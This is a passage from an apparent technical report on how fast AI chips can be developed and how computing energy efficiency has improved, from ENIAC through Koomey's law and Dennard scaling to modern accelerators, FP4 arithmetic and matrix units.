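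The first TPU was much simpler than Jalapeño. It did only 8-bit integer arithmetic for inference and used ordinary memory and an older 28 nm process, which needs fewer layers and so takes less time to manufacture. Google mounted it on a card that fitted into a disk slot in its existing servers, while OpenAI has to install new racks. Still, the TPU shows that a focused team with one customer can develop a chip quickly without AI, which makes it harder to credit OpenAI's models with all of the speed of Jalapeño's development.

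Other large companies have had less success. ETCentric's *OpenAI In-House Chip Could Be Ready for Testing This Year* (2025) quotes Reuters as saying that Microsoft and Meta had struggled to produce satisfactory chips despite years of effort. In June 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft had delayed mass production of its next Maia accelerator by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026. The Information attributed the delay to unplanned design changes, too few staff and high turnover. Microsoft launched the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026.

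Unplanned changes delayed Maia, but OpenAI made major changes to its chip until the RTL freeze and still taped out early. AI may have made late changes easier for OpenAI, but the company's small, experienced team could explain the difference just as well.

### How far AI could shorten the whole path

Suppose a project takes 36 months, half of it before tape-out and half after. If AI makes design *s* times as fast and changes nothing else, then

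total time = 18 ÷ *s* + 18 months

If design were ten times as fast, the project would take 19.8 months. If design took no time, the project would still take 18 months, so faster design alone could at most halve the total. Most published forecasts are about design time. Musk has suggested a nine-month design cycle for Tesla's later chips, and Krishna and colleagues predict three to six months to tape-out for the most complex chips. Adding the 18 months that follow design, those projects would take between 21 and 27 months.

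Further savings have to come after tape-out. In the worked schedule, the first production chips are ready after 59 weeks, and a full respin adds 37 weeks. If half of all projects needed a respin, the average would be about 18 months, as in the example. The table starts from that average and adds one assumption per row.

| Assumption added | Design (months) | After tape-out (months) | Total (months) |
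|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| AI makes design ten times as fast | 1.8 | 18 | 19.8 |
| No chip needs a respin | 1.8 | 13.6 | 15.4 |
| Production wafers start with the samples, and testing takes four weeks | 1.8 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

In the last row, mask-making takes 3 weeks, wafer fabrication 14, and testing and packaging 10. The samples skip the queues, so they reach the laboratory in week 23, and engineers finish testing them just as the first production chips are ready.

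The last row can come true only if developers trust simulation enough to order production wafers before seeing a working chip. Some evidence supports that trust. OpenAI's performance simulator predicts Jalapeño's speed to within 5% of the measured value, and the first samples met their targets for clock speed and power. AI can also speed up the software work once chips arrive. OpenAI says that within two months it achieved high performance on Jalapeño with three open-weight models it had not originally planned to run on the chip. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double in under two weeks at some settings.

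A simulator that predicts a chip's speed does not necessarily find its faults, and Siemens EDA's surveys show no sign yet that AI is preventing respins. A company may also want a second version even when the first works, as OpenAI did with B0. Some tests, such as accelerated ageing, take a fixed amount of time. OpenAI plans to collect reliability data from its data-centre partners through January 2027.

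Two of the table's assumptions therefore seem optimistic for the next few years. Fewer respins are plausible, particularly for companies with programmable chips and good emulators. Starting all production wafers before any testing is a risk that only a rich company would take.

### Factory time and capacity

Factories account for 6.2 months of the eight-month project, and designers cannot shorten that by working faster. If TSMC matched the 50-day cycle that Rapidus has promised, the total would fall from 8.0 to about 6.4 months. But a foundry with more orders than it can fill has little reason to give up output for speed.

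Capacity is a separate limit, since a company with a finished design still needs wafers, memory and packaging. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's supply commitments grew from $119 billion in late April 2026 to $390 billion six months later, and that NVIDIA said demand still exceeded supply. Most of the latest increase came from multi-year agreements to buy memory. Newcomers have to compete for the remaining capacity, and suppliers want guarantees from them. Broadcom reportedly asked for a promise from Microsoft to buy 40% of the Jalapeño chips to secure the first phase of the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*.

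OpenAI aims to have 10 gigawatts of its own chips by 2029. If all of them were Jalapeños, at 160 kilowatts per 128 chips, OpenAI would need about 8 million. At an assumed 30 working dies per wafer, that is roughly 270,000 wafers, or 7,400 a month for three years. TSMC's total N3 capacity was about 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. AI can reduce the number of wafers needed by making circuits smaller or more efficient, and Jalapeño's area savings would matter most for this purpose.

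### Hardware feedback loops

Better chips could lead to better AI, which could then design better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. It was written by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They think each loop could accelerate progress on its own, although the acceleration would start more gradually if it depended on hardware than if software alone drove it. They estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

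That estimate is about how far the loops could go, and the length of a chip project affects how soon they could get there. In six years, a company could complete two rounds of a 36-month loop, between three and four rounds of a 20-month loop, or nine rounds of an eight-month loop. A round ends only when enough chips have been deployed to make a difference to AI research, which is later than first deployment.

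Shorter projects give a one-time gain in efficiency, but do not by themselves make hardware improve at a faster rate afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency rises by 40% a year. At that rate, cutting every project from 36 to 20 months would make each new chip about 57% more efficient than it would otherwise have been, because its design would use ideas 16 months newer. Efficiency would then go on rising by 40% a year, unless AI also found improvements faster. OpenAI's work with AMD suggests that AI can do this for circuits. Better manufacturing processes would take longer to arrive, because TSMC needs five to seven years to develop one and build up capacity for it.

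Judging by Jalapeño, one round of the loop currently takes roughly three years. OpenAI began using its o3-mini model on the design in early 2025, and most of the chips should arrive in late 2027. By November 2026, OpenAI had not yet deployed Jalapeño but was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra on processor design.

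## Performance per watt since 1946

The 40% annual improvement used in earlier sections applies to AI chips, which have existed for less than two decades. Data on computers in general go back to 1946 and show efficiency doubling about every year and a half until around 2000, and more slowly since then. The faster rate became known as Koomey's law, after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey.

### Computations per kilowatt-hour

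In 2011 Koomey, Berard and colleagues, in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, worked out how many computations each of several dozen machines could do with one kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) of electricity:

computations per kWh = computations per hour at full load ÷ kWh used in that hour

ENIAC, the electronic computer the US War Department announced in February 1946, has been rated at 18.2 computations a second. It drew 150 kilowatts, so it did 437 computations per kWh. A 2008 MacBook did 13.3 billion computations a second on 28 watts, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ per kWh, about four trillion times as many.

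The performance figures came mainly from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he compared machines that did very different jobs, from adding columns of numbers to simulating car crashes. No single test could cover them all, so he linked several. For machines built between the Second World War and about 1975, he used a formula that combines word length, memory, calculation time and the time taken to move data in and out. For recent machines, he used benchmarks such as SPEC, a set of realistic programs that includes a chess program and a compiler.

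A "computation" in this series is therefore a unit on an index, not a particular operation. ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second but is rated at only 18, probably because it had almost no memory. Other formulas would give different results. Doubling a computer's memory doubles its score in the formula Nordhaus used for the early machines, but raises a typical 32-bit computer's score by only about 3% in a rival formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Nordhaus also had no data on how much people used each kind of program, so he could not weight the tasks by importance.

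Koomey and colleagues used only measured power, because the figure printed on a computer's power supply is usually two to three times what the machine draws. They relied on US Army surveys for the early computers. Koomey measured some later ones himself, and brought a few to full load by quickly opening 15 browser windows. When Nordhaus had no performance rating for a machine with known power, the team estimated its performance by scaling from a similar machine on his list.

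They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of computations per kWh against time. If the slope is *g* per year, efficiency doubles every ln 2 ÷ *g* years. The intervals below are calculated from the full regression results in an earlier version of the paper, *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (2009).

| Period | Machines | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval (years) |
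|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2009, all machines | 76 | 1.57 | 1.53–1.62 |
| 1946–1958, mostly vacuum tubes | 10 | 1.35 | 0.9–2.4 |
| 1958–1963, tubes to transistors | 19 | 1.18 | 0.6–460 |
| 1963–1981 | 5 | 1.55 | 1.1–2.5 |
| 1981–2009, personal computers only | 31 | 1.49 | 1.4–1.6 |

The 2011 paper extended the personal computer series back to 1975, which changed its doubling time to 1.52 years.

The overall rate is well established, but the rates for the early periods are uncertain. Ten machines are too few to tell whether efficiency grew faster in the vacuum-tube era than later. For 1958 to 1963, the data fit almost any positive rate, because old and new designs were on sale together and their efficiencies differed by a factor of about 100. The overall doubling time is longer than that of any single period because the trend lines for the separate periods do not connect. For example, the Commodore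 64 home computer of 1982 was slightly less efficient than the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976.

### From tubes to microprocessors

A vacuum tube controls a current between metal parts in an evacuated glass bulb, and it needs a heated element to release the electrons. ENIAC had 17,468 tubes and drew 150 kilowatts, or almost 9 watts per tube. Heat made tubes fail, and a computer with thousands of them stopped often, so designers had a strong reason to cut power. They used smaller tubes with lower currents and less capacitance, which also switched faster.

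Unlike vacuum tubes, transistors need no heated element. IBM's 704, a vacuum-tube computer from 1956, drew 75 kilowatts. IBM's transistor-based 7090, from 1959, drew 28 kilowatts and was about ten times as fast, so it did 28 times as many computations per kWh.

From the 1960s, manufacturers put many transistors on one piece of silicon and kept making them smaller, mainly to reduce the cost of each. They also had to reduce the power each transistor used, or the chip would have overheated. In personal computers, efficiency and speed grew at almost the same rate, so power use hardly changed. The IBM PC of 1981 drew 72 watts and a Dell office computer of 2009 drew 74, although the Dell was about 74,000 times as fast.

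### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained how engineers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter. Suppose they divide every dimension of a transistor, and the supply voltage, by a factor *k*:

- Capacitance *C* falls by a factor of *k*, and *V*² by *k*², so the switching energy *CV*² falls by *k*³.
- The transistor can switch *k* times as often, so its power falls by *k*³ ÷ *k* = *k*².
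- Its area also falls by *k*², so the power per square millimetre stays the same.

In a typical generation, *k* was about 1.4. A chip of the same size could then hold twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, while drawing the same power, so it did 2.8 times as much computing per joule. That is one and a half doublings, so a new generation every 2.4 years would give a doubling time of 1.57 years, the same as in Koomey's data.

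The scheme failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on only when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, or the transistor slows down. But the current that leaks through idle transistors grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Typical supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1.2 volts in 2004, which cut switching energy by a factor of 17 on top of the savings from lower capacitance. In the two decades since, they have fallen only to about 0.75 volts, which cut switching energy by a further factor of 2.6.

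If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor by a factor of 1.4 cuts its switching energy by a factor of only 1.4. Running it 1.4 times as fast then uses up the whole saving, and because twice as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per square millimetre doubles. Chip companies therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several lower-power processor cores on one chip. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) described this shift and warned that total chip power would soon limit performance again.

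With fixed voltage and a new generation every two years, smaller transistors alone would double efficiency only every four years. Efficiency improved faster than that after 2000 because voltages still fell a little and designers found other savings.

### The slowdown after 2000

Koomey later looked separately at the recent machines in the 2011 data. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he explains that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000, and he attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. New data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 lay almost exactly on the same trend line.

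The slowdown was already visible in the 2009 version of the data. The median 2009 machine did about 7.5 times as many computations per kWh as the median 2001 machine, which implies a doubling time of 2.8 years. A single trend line fitted to all 63 years hid the change because progress before 2000 had been so fast.

Koomey and colleagues had expected the old rate to continue. Doubling every 1.57 years would have raised efficiency about 1,800-fold between 2009 and 2026, while doubling every 2.6 years would have raised it 93-fold. A 2009 forecast based on the long trend would therefore have been too high by a factor of about 20.

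### AI accelerators

Epoch AI's figure of 40% a year comes from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024), which found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. The underlying database now covers over 180 accelerators and excludes CPUs. Epoch AI takes most of its figures from manufacturers' datasheets, so it divides peak speed by rated power, whereas Koomey used measured power.

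In 2023, Epoch AI published a slower estimate, with efficiency doubling about every three years. That estimate was for 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), while the later one is for FP16 arithmetic on tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices. NVIDIA introduced tensor cores with the V100 in 2017. They use less energy per operation because they use each number they fetch for several operations. Between the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022, FP16 operations per joule rose 20-fold, while ordinary FP32 operations per joule rose only 2.7-fold.

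The next table uses the manufacturers' published specifications for dense FP16 arithmetic, with each chip dated by its announcement.

| Chip | Year | Trillion FLOP per second | Watts | Trillion FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA P100 | 2016 | 21 | 300 | 0.07 |
| NVIDIA V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 0.42 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.4 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 |
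| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2,500 | 1,400 | 1.8 |

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. From the P100 to the B200, efficiency grew by 54% a year. Starting one year later, with the V100, the rate is 27%. The difference comes from the one-time introduction of tensor cores. Epoch AI's figure of 40% lies between the two.

The measured gain also depends on which chips are compared. The most efficient chip in Rahman's analysis was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP per joule. The B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, but only about 7% more efficient than the MTIA.

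Recent chips' FP16 efficiency has fallen behind the trend of 40% a year. At that rate, starting from the H100, it would have reached 3.9 trillion FLOP per joule by 2025, well above both the B200 and the MI355X. Manufacturers have concentrated on arithmetic with fewer bits, and the B200 does about 9 trillion operations per joule in FP4. The makers of the 2026 chips, Rubin and the MI455X, likewise advertise mainly 4-bit and 8-bit speeds. In November 2026 Epoch AI still gave the overall rate as roughly 40%. For a developer who needs 16-bit arithmetic, 27% a year is a safer assumption. At 27%, efficiency doubles over a three-year chip project, instead of rising by a factor of 2.7.

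Unlike personal computers, accelerators have come to use much more power. From the V100 to the MI355X, speed rose 20-fold but efficiency rose only a little more than fourfold, so power increased from 300 to 1,400 watts.

### The Green500

The Green500 ranks supercomputers by their FP64 operations per joule on HPL, the linear-equation benchmark. The results are measured for whole machines, including their CPUs and networks. The leader of the first list, in November 2007, was an IBM Blue Gene/P that achieved 0.36 billion FLOP per joule. TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) lists the latest leader, KAIROS at the University of Toulouse, at 73.28 billion. The record has risen about 205-fold in 19 years, doubling every 2.5 years, which is close to Koomey's revised rate.

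Almost all of that growth came before mid-2024. The German machine JEDI had already reached 72.7 billion when it led the list for the second time in November 2024, according to TOP500 (2024). KAIROS took the lead in November 2025 with less than 1% more, and the ten most efficient machines did not change between June and November 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports. All ten use chips announced in 2022 or 2023.

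One reason is a shortage of new machines. Only 27 joined the main list of 500 in November, the fewest in its history, which ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes to AI data centres taking the available hardware. Another reason is that newer AI chips are often worse at FP64, because designers use the silicon for smaller number formats. The new American supercomputer Lux has over 4,000 MI355X chips and a peak of 317 × 10¹⁵ FP64 operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). At 1,400 watts, each chip does about 0.057 trillion FP64 operations per joule, about 40% fewer than the H100.

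Size also affects the ranking. KAIROS draws 46 kilowatts. The second-ranked machine has the same architecture but draws 160 kilowatts, and is 3% less efficient because more of its power goes into connecting the parts. El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer, draws almost 30 megawatts and delivers about 61 billion FLOP per joule.

### The rates on a common scale

If efficiency doubles every *T* years, it rises by a factor of 2^(10/*T*) in a decade. An annual growth rate of *r* gives a ten-year factor of (1 + *r*)¹⁰.

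| Series | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum-tube era, 1946–1958 | 1.35 | 67% | 170-fold |
| Personal computers, 1975–2009 | 1.52 | 58% | 96-fold |
| All computers, 1946–2009 | 1.57 | 55% | 83-fold |
| AI accelerators, FP16 (Epoch AI, 2024) | 2.1 | 40% | 29-fold |
| Green500 leaders, FP64, 2007–2026 | 2.5 | 32% | 16-fold |
| Computers at full load after 2000 | 2.6 | 31% | 14-fold |
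| AI accelerators, FP32 (Epoch AI, 2023) | 3.0 | 26% | 10-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time compound, so rounding 1.57 years to 1.5 raises the projected growth per decade from 83-fold to 100-fold. AI accelerators have improved faster than other computers since 2000, but more slowly than computers did before then. Part of their lead over other computers comes from tensor cores.

### What these series leave out

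All of these figures are for computers at full load, but most computers are idle most of the time. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD, writing in Electronic Design in 2016, cited a benchmark in which laptops run at peak output for only 1 to 2% of the time. They proposed measuring efficiency in typical use by dividing a computer's maximum speed by its average power. By that measure, AMD's laptop chips doubled their efficiency every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, because engineers had learned to switch off parts that were not in use. Servers from many manufacturers showed the same pattern, with efficiency doubling every 2.9 years at full load and every 1.7 years at 10% load.

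These gains run out as idle power approaches zero. They also matter less for AI, since companies try to keep expensive accelerators busy. Koomey and Naffziger noted that for large operators such as Google, whose servers are busier than most, efficiency was improving at about the full-load rate.

None of the series includes the power used to cool the building. In the mid-2000s, a typical data centre used about as much power for cooling and power conversion as for its computers. The best ones now use only about a tenth as much as their computers do. That change nearly doubled the computing they get from each unit of electricity, but at most about another 10% can be saved this way.

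Datasheet figures also ignore memory, which often limits the speed of a language model. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents, which FLOP per joule does not measure.

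Finally, the meaning of "computation" keeps changing. Lux can do 126 times as many FP4 operations a second as FP64 operations, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Sometimes low-precision operations are just as useful. In the HPL-MxP benchmark, a computer solves a set of linear equations mostly at low precision and then refines the answer. El Capitan runs it 9.2 times as fast as the ordinary benchmark, according to IT-Online. Other scientific problems have no such shortcut.

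### Correct answers per joule

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, counted correct answers instead of computations, so they didn't have to define a computation. They gave over a million chat and reasoning questions to models small enough to run on a laptop or workstation. For chat, an answer counted as correct if another model judged it at least as good as one from a much larger model. They divided the share of correct answers by the average energy used per question.

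This measure rose 18-fold in 16 months. Better models contributed a factor of 3.0 and better accelerators a factor of 5.9. Taken literally, the accelerator gain is 3.8-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold in Epoch AI's series.

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of chips. For 2023, the study uses NVIDIA's Quadro RTX 6000, which was already five years old, and for 2025 it uses Apple's M4 Max, from 2024. If the factor of 5.9 compares these two chips, it covers about six years of hardware development, not 16 months, and the rate is 34% a year, close to Epoch AI's figure.

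The team's energy measurements could also favour the newer chip. On the Apple computer, they counted only the power used by the graphics part of the processor, while NVIDIA's software reports power for the whole graphics card, including its memory. They also ran one question at a time, as a person with a laptop would. On data-centre hardware, they found that processing 64 questions together gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule as processing them one at a time, a bigger gain than the one from the newer accelerators.

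The paper's title refers to a different measure, accuracy per watt, which rose only 5.3-fold in two years. Models contributed a factor of 3.1 and hardware a factor of 1.7. Accuracy per watt doesn't include time, so a chip that takes twice as long for each answer at the same power scores the same but uses twice the energy. Accuracy per joule is therefore the better guide to electricity use.

More accurate models have raised this measure, but that gain cannot continue for long. The best local model answered 23.2% of the questions correctly in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. A perfect model would raise that share by only another factor of 1.4. After that, a better model could raise the measure only by using less energy for each answer.

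## Energy spent on arithmetic

A language model's arithmetic consists almost entirely of multiply-adds, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Each multiply-add counts as two operations. The H100 uses 1.4 picojoules per multiply-add at its peak FP16 rate, and NVIDIA's Rubin uses about 0.13 in FP4. Those figures include the energy used by everything else the chip does.

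The arithmetic alone uses less energy. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, reproduces measurements by the engineer Mark Horowitz for an old 45 nm process.

| Number format | Multiply (pJ) | Add (pJ) | Both (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| FP16 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

A GPU on that process also used about 30 picojoules to read each instruction and collect its inputs. Engineers have since reduced the total with better transistors, lower voltages, numbers with fewer bits, and instructions that do more arithmetic at once.

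### Manufacturing process

Smaller transistors and shorter wires take less energy to switch. *Defying Moore* gives the power of the same circuit on successive processes, with 12 nm set to 1:

| Process | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

At equal clock speed, power is proportional to energy per operation, so a 3 nm chip does about 2.3 times as many operations per joule as a 12 nm chip. A 5 nm chip already achieves all of that gain.

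TSMC puts the saving from 16 nm to N7 at 55%, close to the 53% implied by the table. But Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* describes a TSMC slide on which every major generation, including N3, cuts power by about 30%. TSMC has an interest in reporting high figures, but the table's 3 nm entry is probably too pessimistic, because the scaling equations behind the table date from 2017 and cover processes only down to 7 nm.

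The slide shows a 4.2-fold gain in efficiency over the ten years from N7 to A14, or about 15% a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 4.8 years.

Here are the announced savings from N3E to the end of TSMC's roadmap:

| Step | Power saved at equal speed | Gain in operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2 | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43 |
| N2 to A14 | 27% | 1.37 |
| N3E to N2P | 36% | 1.56 |
| N2P to A16 | 15–20% | 1.18–1.25 |
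| A16 to A12 | 27% (assumed) | 1.37 |

The N2 range comes from Jacobs. TSMC has not published a figure for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2.

Multiplying the gains from each step makes a chip 1.8 to 2.0 times as energy-efficient if it moves from N3E to A14, and 2.5 to 2.7 times if it moves from N3E through N2P and A16 to A12. The first accelerators on A12 could arrive in about 2030. Rubin uses N3P, a refinement of N3E, so its successors would gain slightly less than these figures.

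These savings apply to logic circuits, and memory may not improve as quickly. If a third of an accelerator's power went to parts that did not improve, a 2.5-fold gain in the rest would raise the whole chip's efficiency only 1.7-fold. According to TSMC's slide, AI-assisted layout and an optimised arrangement of the metal layers can also cut power by 7%.

### Voltage and clock speed

Halving the supply voltage would cut the switching energy, *CV*², by three quarters. Borkar (2016), in *Energy Efficient Electronics*, gives measurements from an experimental 32 nm Intel processor that could run across an unusually wide range of voltages.

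| Supply voltage | Clock speed | Power | Million instructions per joule | Gain over 1.2 V | Gain predicted from *V*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 V | 915 MHz | 737 mW | 1,240 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.45 V | 60 MHz | 10 mW | 5,830 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.28 V | 3 MHz | 2 mW | 1,500 | 1.2 | 18 |

The gain shrinks again at the lowest voltage because of leakage. At 0.28 volts, each instruction takes about 300 times as long as at 1.2 volts, and the energy leaked in that time offsets most of the saving in switching energy. The most efficient voltage is a little above the transistors' threshold.

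Even at 0.45 volts, the processor ran at a fifteenth of its full speed, so a company would need 15 times as much silicon to do the same work in the same time. AI arithmetic is easy to divide among many small units, but the extra silicon is expensive.

A research chip from NVIDIA gives an idea of how much more chip area is needed when voltage is lowered to save energy. Made on a 5 nm process, it does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at 0.46 volts, its lowest voltage. That is about six times Rubin's efficiency at peak FP4 speed, although half of the research chip's inputs in that test were zeros. Its clock runs at 1,760 MHz at the highest voltage but 152 MHz at the lowest. At 152 MHz, its 0.153 square millimetres do about 0.31 trillion operations a second. Matching Rubin's 35,000 trillion would take roughly 17,000 square millimetres, ten times the area of Rubin's two main dies, not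 counting the circuits that connect to HBM.

Operators can make a smaller version of this trade themselves by running chips at lower power. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, report that Rubin has two default power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. The higher setting raises a whole rack's power by 20% but its speed by much less. In a simple model where voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, power grows with the cube of speed, so going from 1,800 to 2,300 watts makes the chip only about 9% faster. Several large customers have run earlier GPUs below full power for this reason.

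### Smaller numbers

A multiplier works much like long multiplication. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds the results, so multiplying two *n*-bit numbers takes *n*² one-bit products. In a floating-point format, the chip multiplies the significant digits, including a leading 1 that the format does not store, and adds the exponents.

| Format | Digits multiplied | One-bit products |
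|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| FP8 (four exponent bits) | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 |

Horowitz found that a 32-bit integer multiplication took 15.5 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, close to the factor of 16 that this rule predicts. *Is Finer Better?* (2026) uses the same rule to choose between formats.

Using fewer bits per number improves a whole chip less than it improves the chip's multipliers. NUS Newsroom's *The engine behind the AI revolution*, reporting on a May 2026 lecture by Dally, says that NVIDIA's moves from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4 each roughly quadrupled energy efficiency. But the H100 is only twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, and Rubin is only twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Halving the number of bits halves the wires and memory cells each number needs, while the multiplier shrinks by about three quarters.

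The running total shrinks even less, because it needs more digits than the numbers going into it to keep rounding from erasing small products. *MIAO* (2026) models a grid of 256 multiply-add units for 8-bit numbers. Cutting the running total's mantissa from seven bits to five saved 13.9% of the grid's energy, while cutting the exponent from eight bits to five saved only 0.9%.

Designers can save area by adding several products in one shared unit instead of a chain of separate multiply-adders. In the 28 nm design described in *MFSA* (2026), the separate units take 1.5 times the area of a shared one in FP16, 2.5 times in FP8 and 4.5 times in FP4. As the multipliers shrink, the adding and rounding circuits around them take up a larger share of the area.

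A 4-bit floating-point number can represent only zero and seven sizes from 0.5 to 6, each positive or negative. To cover a wider range, chips give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, uses one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, so each number takes an average of 4.5 bits.

There is some room to improve number formats without changing the number of bits. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, found that 8-bit integers with shared scales were more accurate than FP8 and used less energy. At four bits, floating point was usually more accurate, unless they first applied a rotation that spreads unusually large values across the block. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) also found that rotated 4-bit integers were the most accurate of the 4-bit formats it analysed. However, more elaborate formats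 can use more energy. In *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026), a multiply-add unit for a more flexible 4-bit format was 25% less efficient than an NVFP4 unit, though the difference would be smaller in a GPU that already supports many formats.

### Accuracy at four bits and below

Developers can train models largely in FP4. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in its NVFP4 format, and the model's error on new text stayed close to that of an FP8 version throughout training, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Switching to 16-bit arithmetic near the end narrowed the gap.

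A later comparison, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), shows how much of the model has to stay in higher precision. The researchers trained two models on a trillion tokens each, using the best combination of techniques they found and keeping the last 15% of the layers in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range and fewer digits than FP16. The final training loss was less than 1.2% above that of a full BF16 run for a model with 8 billion parameters, and less than 0.81% above it for one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. When every layer of the smaller model was in FP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens, which a shorter test would have missed. The ranking of the techniques also did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

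Those 16-bit layers take up a surprising share of the time on Rubin, which does 35,000 trillion operations a second in FP4, 17,500 trillion in FP8 and only 4,000 trillion in BF16. If every layer needs the same amount of arithmetic and the chip runs at its peak rates, the average speed is

1 ÷ (0.85/35,000 + 0.15/4,000) ≈ 16,200 trillion operations a second

This is slightly slower than doing everything in FP8. On Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, the same mixture would be nearly 40% faster than FP8, because Blackwell's 16-bit units are only four times slower than its FP4 units. To benefit from FP4 training on Rubin, developers will need to keep fewer layers in 16 bits or move some of those layers to FP8.

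Running a trained model tolerates low precision better than training does, but four bits still seems close to the practical minimum. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compares models after conversion to fewer bits, including on reworded or otherwise altered questions. For a fixed total number of bits, 4-bit models gave the most accurate answers. Below four bits, the models' behaviour changed too much for extra parameters to compensate. There were exceptions, such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that was about as accurate at three bits as at four.

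Training a model at low precision from the start might work better than converting it afterwards. *Linger and Lose* (2026) tested this on small models, including ternary ones, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Below four bits, the models retained far less of the knowledge they had been trained on. Under a standard training schedule, retention fell from 0.36 at 2.5 million parameters to 0.06 at 50 million. The larger ternary models had learned much of the material before losing it, and whether they lost it depended on the schedule. A better schedule might therefore make ternary models usable, but the models tested were too small to show whether it would work at commercial scale.

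Using fewer than 4 bits would bring only a modest further gain. Designers halved the number of bits three times to get from FP32 to FP4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. A 2-bit format with the same shared scales would take 2.5 bits per number instead of 4.5, a saving of less than half. An FP4 multiplier already has only four one-bit products to compute, so removing it would save little. Storing weights in fewer bits also does not by itself shrink the numbers they multiply, which usually need more precision. A company still working in 16 bits can gain a lot by switching to FP4, but chip designers can expect at most about another factor of two from formats with fewer bits.

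### Matrix units

CPUs, which look ahead and reorder instructions to save time, spend the most energy on handling instructions. Dally cites a 28 nm CPU that used 250 picojoules per instruction, while the 16-bit addition itself took 0.032 picojoules. GPUs are simpler, but they still spent 30 picojoules on overhead for a 1.5-picojoule calculation.

Matrix units, such as NVIDIA's tensor cores, spread that overhead over many calculations, because a single instruction multiplies two matrices. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices, for example, takes 64 multiply-adds and uses each input number four times.

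| Instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| Four FP16 multiply-adds | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| FP16 matrix multiplication | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 | 30 | 16% |

When each FP16 matrix instruction performs 64 multiply-adds, the total energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2, a 14-fold improvement. Most of that gain can't be repeated, because eliminating all the remaining overhead would make FP16 matrix multiplication only about 1.3 times as efficient as it is now.

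### A specialised design on an old process

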